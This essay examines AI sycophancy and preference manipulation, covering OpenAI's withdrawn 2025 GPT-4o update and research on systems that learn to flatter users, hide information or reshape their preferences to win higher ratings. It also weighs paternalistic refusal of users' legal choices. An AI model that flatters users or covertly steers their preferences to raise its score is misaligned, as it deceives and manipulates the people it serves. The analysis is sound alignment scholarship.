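In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the following month, explained that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The few users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, though some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

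The ratings were therefore only part of the cause, but they could contribute because people rate an answer after reading it, so the answer can influence the rating. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that training on such ratings can teach a model to win approval by flattering users, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Many people objected to the new GPT-4o once they noticed what it was doing, so their approval of single answers was a poor guide to whether they wanted such a chatbot.

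AI companies have since published policies that mention reflection directly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives. If someone chooses a legal but dangerous activity, Claude may express concern but should accept that the choice is theirs. OpenAI's Model Spec said in 2025 that its assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", and told the assistant not to steer users toward an agenda of its own. That October, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional dependence on the assistant.

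Because Anthropic's standard uses the word "would", it refers to an idealized preference, which the model has to guess. This is easy when somebody wants a working spreadsheet and has no interest in formulas. It is harder with Nadia, whose two informed advisers disagreed about her cigarettes. If she asks for help ordering a packet, the passage on personal decisions suggests that Claude should help her, perhaps after mentioning what she said at breakfast. These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI already intended ChatGPT not to be sycophantic when it released the April update, so we need other evidence to know how the models actually behave.

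### Preferences that the system can change

A system that talks to Nadia every day may change her preferences, though so far we have assumed that it only infers them, accurately or not. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore this instruction and order fast food. This is Schelling's problem of which self to obey, and it would arise with a human helper too. But suppose the company has trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. If soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well, the assistant may learn to soothe her. She then eats fast food without guilt and is sincerely glad of the help, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

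Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with an extension of the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes actions, each action changes the situation, and a fixed reward function scores the result. They replace the fixed function with a family of them:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action, and s′ is the situation that follows. The new symbol, θ, stands for everything in the person's mind that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. The action can change θ as well as the situation, so the same event can get different scores depending on whether we use her evaluation from before or after the change.

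In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theory videos. He would now rate each showing at −100, but after one showing he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each at +100. We can assume that being left alone is always worth 0 to him, and compare a system that does nothing with one that shows him three videos.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show three videos |
|---|---|---|
| **Scored by his initial preferences** | 0 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
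| **Scored by his preferences at each moment** | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| **Scored by his final preferences** | 0 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Only Bob's initial preferences favor leaving him alone. If we score each moment by the preferences he has at that moment, the first video lowers the total, but the next two raise it by more. If we score by his final preferences, even a single video is worth showing. A system built to get the highest score would therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist under either rule, even if deceiving him were not one of its goals.

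According to Carroll and colleagues, current methods roughly resemble all three rules. Training a recommender system on accumulated clicks is closest to scoring by preferences at each moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is closest to scoring by final preferences. A developer who learns someone's preferences once and then trains a system on them for a long time is scoring by initial preferences.

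The scores in the table, which make initial preferences look like the safe choice, don't depend on what the videos are about. Suppose the videos are singing lessons, and Bob is shy and dreads them but loves singing after the first one. The scores are the same, but most people would now favor the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to determine which preferences should count.

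Scoring by initial preferences can also trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep sending him conspiracy videos, and if he begins to have doubts it will try to bring him back. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its goals from a patient, Charlie, while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. It may keep encouraging those habits after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Initial preferences can also lead a system to change the person it serves. In a story adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate each further day of it at −10.

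Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple kind of case, in which a person can change only once and can't change back. They prove that if the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximizes the sum of its moment-by-moment scores will always bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Suppose an assistant can score an average of 6 a day with Nadia as she is and 7 a day if she no longer minds smoking, but changing her annoys her enough to lower the total by 20. The higher daily score makes up for that loss after 20 days, so an assistant that plans only a week ahead would leave her as she is. Short planning has its own dangers, though, since a system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait even if it leaves readers disillusioned with everything the system recommends.

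Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all, and none of them avoids both bad influence and excessive caution. One rule picks out a single set of preferences as the correct one, as coherent extrapolated volition does, but then somebody has to say which set that is. Their own most cautious proposal allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the person could come to have

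where EU_θ is the total score that the policy can expect by the lights of θ. This would protect Bob from the videos, because his present self objects to them. It would forbid the singing lessons for the same reason. A system that obeyed the rule could do very little for anyone who might come to see things differently. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem, and perhaps AI systems could too.

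### Judging a change by how it ends

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is hopeless to try to keep AI systems from influencing preferences, and propose to govern the influence. A system would try to improve a person's well-being, as best it could estimate it, within limits on how it may change her. They call these limits "meta-preferences", but they are rules for the system and need not be anything that the person wants. The one closest to our subject is reflective endorsement. It compares the whole course of events, τ, with the preferences that she has at the end, θ_T:

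D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

D measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, and it is high if she wishes some easily available part of τ had gone differently. The rule allows D to be at most ε.

The rule is a sensible way to catch a system that pleases people now but leaves them with regrets. But a system can also satisfy the rule by changing θ_T. After his three videos, Bob looks back with satisfaction, so D is zero.

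The rule can favor the worse system. Suppose Nadia uses one of two assistants for six months. The first helps her smoke less, as she asked. At the end she smokes twice a week, is still torn, and sometimes wishes she hadn't bothered, so D is 2. The second agrees warmly with whatever she says about small pleasures until she stops minding that she smokes, and D is 0. If ε is 1, only the second assistant is acceptable. Another of Kanwal and Tran's rules, inner coherence, limits the conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper commitments. It also favors the second assistant, since her conflict lasts for months while she works on it with the first.

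Kanwal and Tran have other rules that might stop the second assistant. One of them, bounded influence, limits how far a person's preferences may depart from what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system. Suppose Nadia's objection to smoking measures 6 out of 10 and would have stayed there. If the assistant lowers it by half a point a month for six months, the monthly gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, which add up to 10.5. A limit of 5 on the total would rule this out. But Nadia may be so evenly divided that losing a single point would settle the matter. If the assistant lowered her objection by a sixth of a point each month, she would lose that point in six months, but the gaps would add up to only 3.5, which is within the limit.

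The result also depends on the baseline. If Nadia would otherwise have talked to friends who tell her not to worry, the assistant's influence looks smaller. Because the formula compares average preferences, an assistant equally likely to push her three points up or three points down would appear to have no influence on her.

A further rule, epistemic integrity, forbids a system from acting in ways expected to increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. It would forbid most conspiracy videos and stop an assistant from telling Nadia that one cigarette a day is harmless, but it would still let an assistant carefully choose which true things to tell her. The last rule, empowerment, requires a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what the person wants. This probably protects Nadia best, since she is unsure herself, but Kanwal and Tran describe the rule only in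 words and haven't yet made it a formal limit.

So a system could meet the endorsement rule by shaping the preferences used to judge it. The other rules would make this harder but not impossible. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their rules are complete or uniquely correct. They accept that someone still has to decide which changes are improvements, and that a baseline of no intervention works poorly for addiction, because an addicted person may need help to regain control.

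One could add a rule that the earlier Nadia must accept the method used to change her. She may not know what she will come to want, but she can say at the start that she would accept being changed by evidence, practice or open argument, and not by flattery. Bob would presumably refuse the videos, while a shy man might well agree to try singing. The rule resembles self-binding directives for people with bipolar disorder, who agree beforehand to a treatment and not to whatever they will later approve of. It would protect someone less if a system had shaped them before anyone asked, and it couldn't cover methods nobody had thought of.

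### Asking people to reflect first

A developer could also try to get better preferences by helping people think before the system learns from them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a program that does this through conversation. A person says what she thinks of several examples of a computer agent's behavior. A language model guesses which features she is going by, suggests others she might consider, and asks for her response. It then asks about a case where her judgment is hard to predict. A language model uses the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new behavior, so each person gets her own reward model.

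In the first of two studies, 21 people at the University of Waterloo defined "respectful" behavior for an agent that gathers apples in orchards belonging to several owners. Each then labeled 50 scenarios. The program predicted their labels with 68 percent accuracy when it used the reflective conversation, compared with 59 percent for a similar program without it. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and accuracy was 65 percent with the conversation and 53 percent without it. Random guessing would score about 50 percent in both studies.

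Conversation was most useful where people disagreed. Participants had quite different ideas of respect, and a conventional model trained on everyone's pooled labels did no better than chance. They agreed more about the car, where a simple model trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached 79 percent accuracy, much higher than the conversational program. When people can supply plenty of examples, asking them to reflect may be unnecessary.

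The program also changed some of the answers it was meant to learn. Several participants revised their idea of respect because of features the language model had suggested. Blair and colleagues see this as reflection working as intended, and it may be. But participants labeled the scenarios after the conversation, so part of the program's success may come from leading people toward views it could then predict. One could test this by having a second group talk to a program that suggests different features. If the two groups ended up with different ideas of respect, we would want a reason to count either as the considered one.

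*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader proposal, which is to stop treating preferences as the thing to learn. A ranking of options looks the same whether it records an impulse, an addiction, social pressure or a deep commitment. It also leaves out reasons, so someone who puts her career before her friends out of ambition has the same ranking as someone who does so because her parents insist. Economists and philosophers have tried to repair preferences by asking what people would prefer with full information, by discarding choices made under bad conditions, or by appealing to metapreferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that each repair relies on a judgment that the preferences don't supply, such as what counts as a bad condition. Their reply is close to the argument that nobody can take sides neutrally.

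They also object to writing values down as plain text, which is how companies write constitutions and policies for their models. Suppose a policy says "be helpful" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse, or explain the underlying ideas, and the policy's wording alone doesn't settle which of these is helpful.

Instead they want models of value with more structure. In one version, from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, a value is something a person attends to when she makes a choice that matters to her, and that she doesn't care about merely as a means. The researchers asked Americans how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people began with answers such as telling her what the Bible says. When an interviewing program asked what they were attending to, they mentioned things like whether she could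 talk to a trusted person with more experience of life. Participants also judged which values it would be wiser to follow in which situations, and the researchers combined these judgments into a map. In a representative sample, 89 percent thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value was not ranked first.

This approach is attractive in Nadia's case. An assistant could ask what she cares about in her evenings and learn that she wants ten quiet minutes outside and doesn't like needing anything at a fixed hour. It might then suggest tea on the balcony, which serves both. It couldn't work this out from knowing only that she ranks smoking above not smoking. The approach closely resembles Watson's distinction between valuing and merely desiring, but adds a way to tell them apart.

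Edelman and colleagues say that they constrain only the form of values and leave people free to fill in the content, but it is doubtful that the two separate so neatly. They want systems to tell values apart from tastes, fads and addictions, so somebody has to decide whether Nadia's pleasure in smoking counts as a value. If she says that she attends to the taste of the tobacco and the glow in the dark, and doesn't want them for the sake of anything else, she seems to meet the definition. An assistant that classified her pleasure as addiction anyway would be overruling her. Edelman and colleagues also list as an open question how to tell whether an assistant is helping somebody think about her values or subtly manipulating her.

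### Paternalism and the exploitation of impulse

A company that serves the preferences people hold on reflection can be accused of paternalism, because it gives them something other than what they choose. If it follows their clicks instead, it can be accused of exploiting impulses they would rather not have. Both accusations can be fair, but they apply most strongly to different things a system does.

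An assistant has no more right to refuse to order Nadia's cigarettes because her better self would want it to than Tomas would have to come back from the shop without them. Alice's assistant is in a different position because she told it to refuse. Even then, making her wait a while would be better than refusing outright, because she may have learned something since she gave the instruction. The phone limits people set for themselves work in much the same way, and many people keep them.

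The charge of paternalism is weak when a feed chooses among thousands of posts that nobody requested. Nadia didn't ask for the furious thread, so a company that shows her something else isn't refusing a request. The company has to rank the posts somehow, and if it ranks them by predicted replies, it has already judged that provoking her serves her. The charge is weaker still if she can switch to a simple list of recent posts, as Twitter's users could.

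The charge of exploitation also needs qualifying, because Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Engagement ranking therefore doesn't give people only what they regret. The participants' complaint was about political tweets. A company may not have to choose between its users' stated wishes and its own income. Milli and colleagues mention a workshop of 18 experts on seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. The main obstacle they describe is that people click constantly but rarely answer surveys, so a program has much less survey data to learn from.

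Surveys are also easier to defend than guesses about what people would want. If a platform asks Nadia whether she wants more posts like the furious thread, it can act on her answer and let her change it later. If she says yes, it should show her the posts. A chatbot that infers from her tone that she would be happier without cigarettes, and gradually steers her away from them, gives her no chance to confirm or correct its guess. Even if it is right about what is good for her, she might still object if she knew what it was doing.
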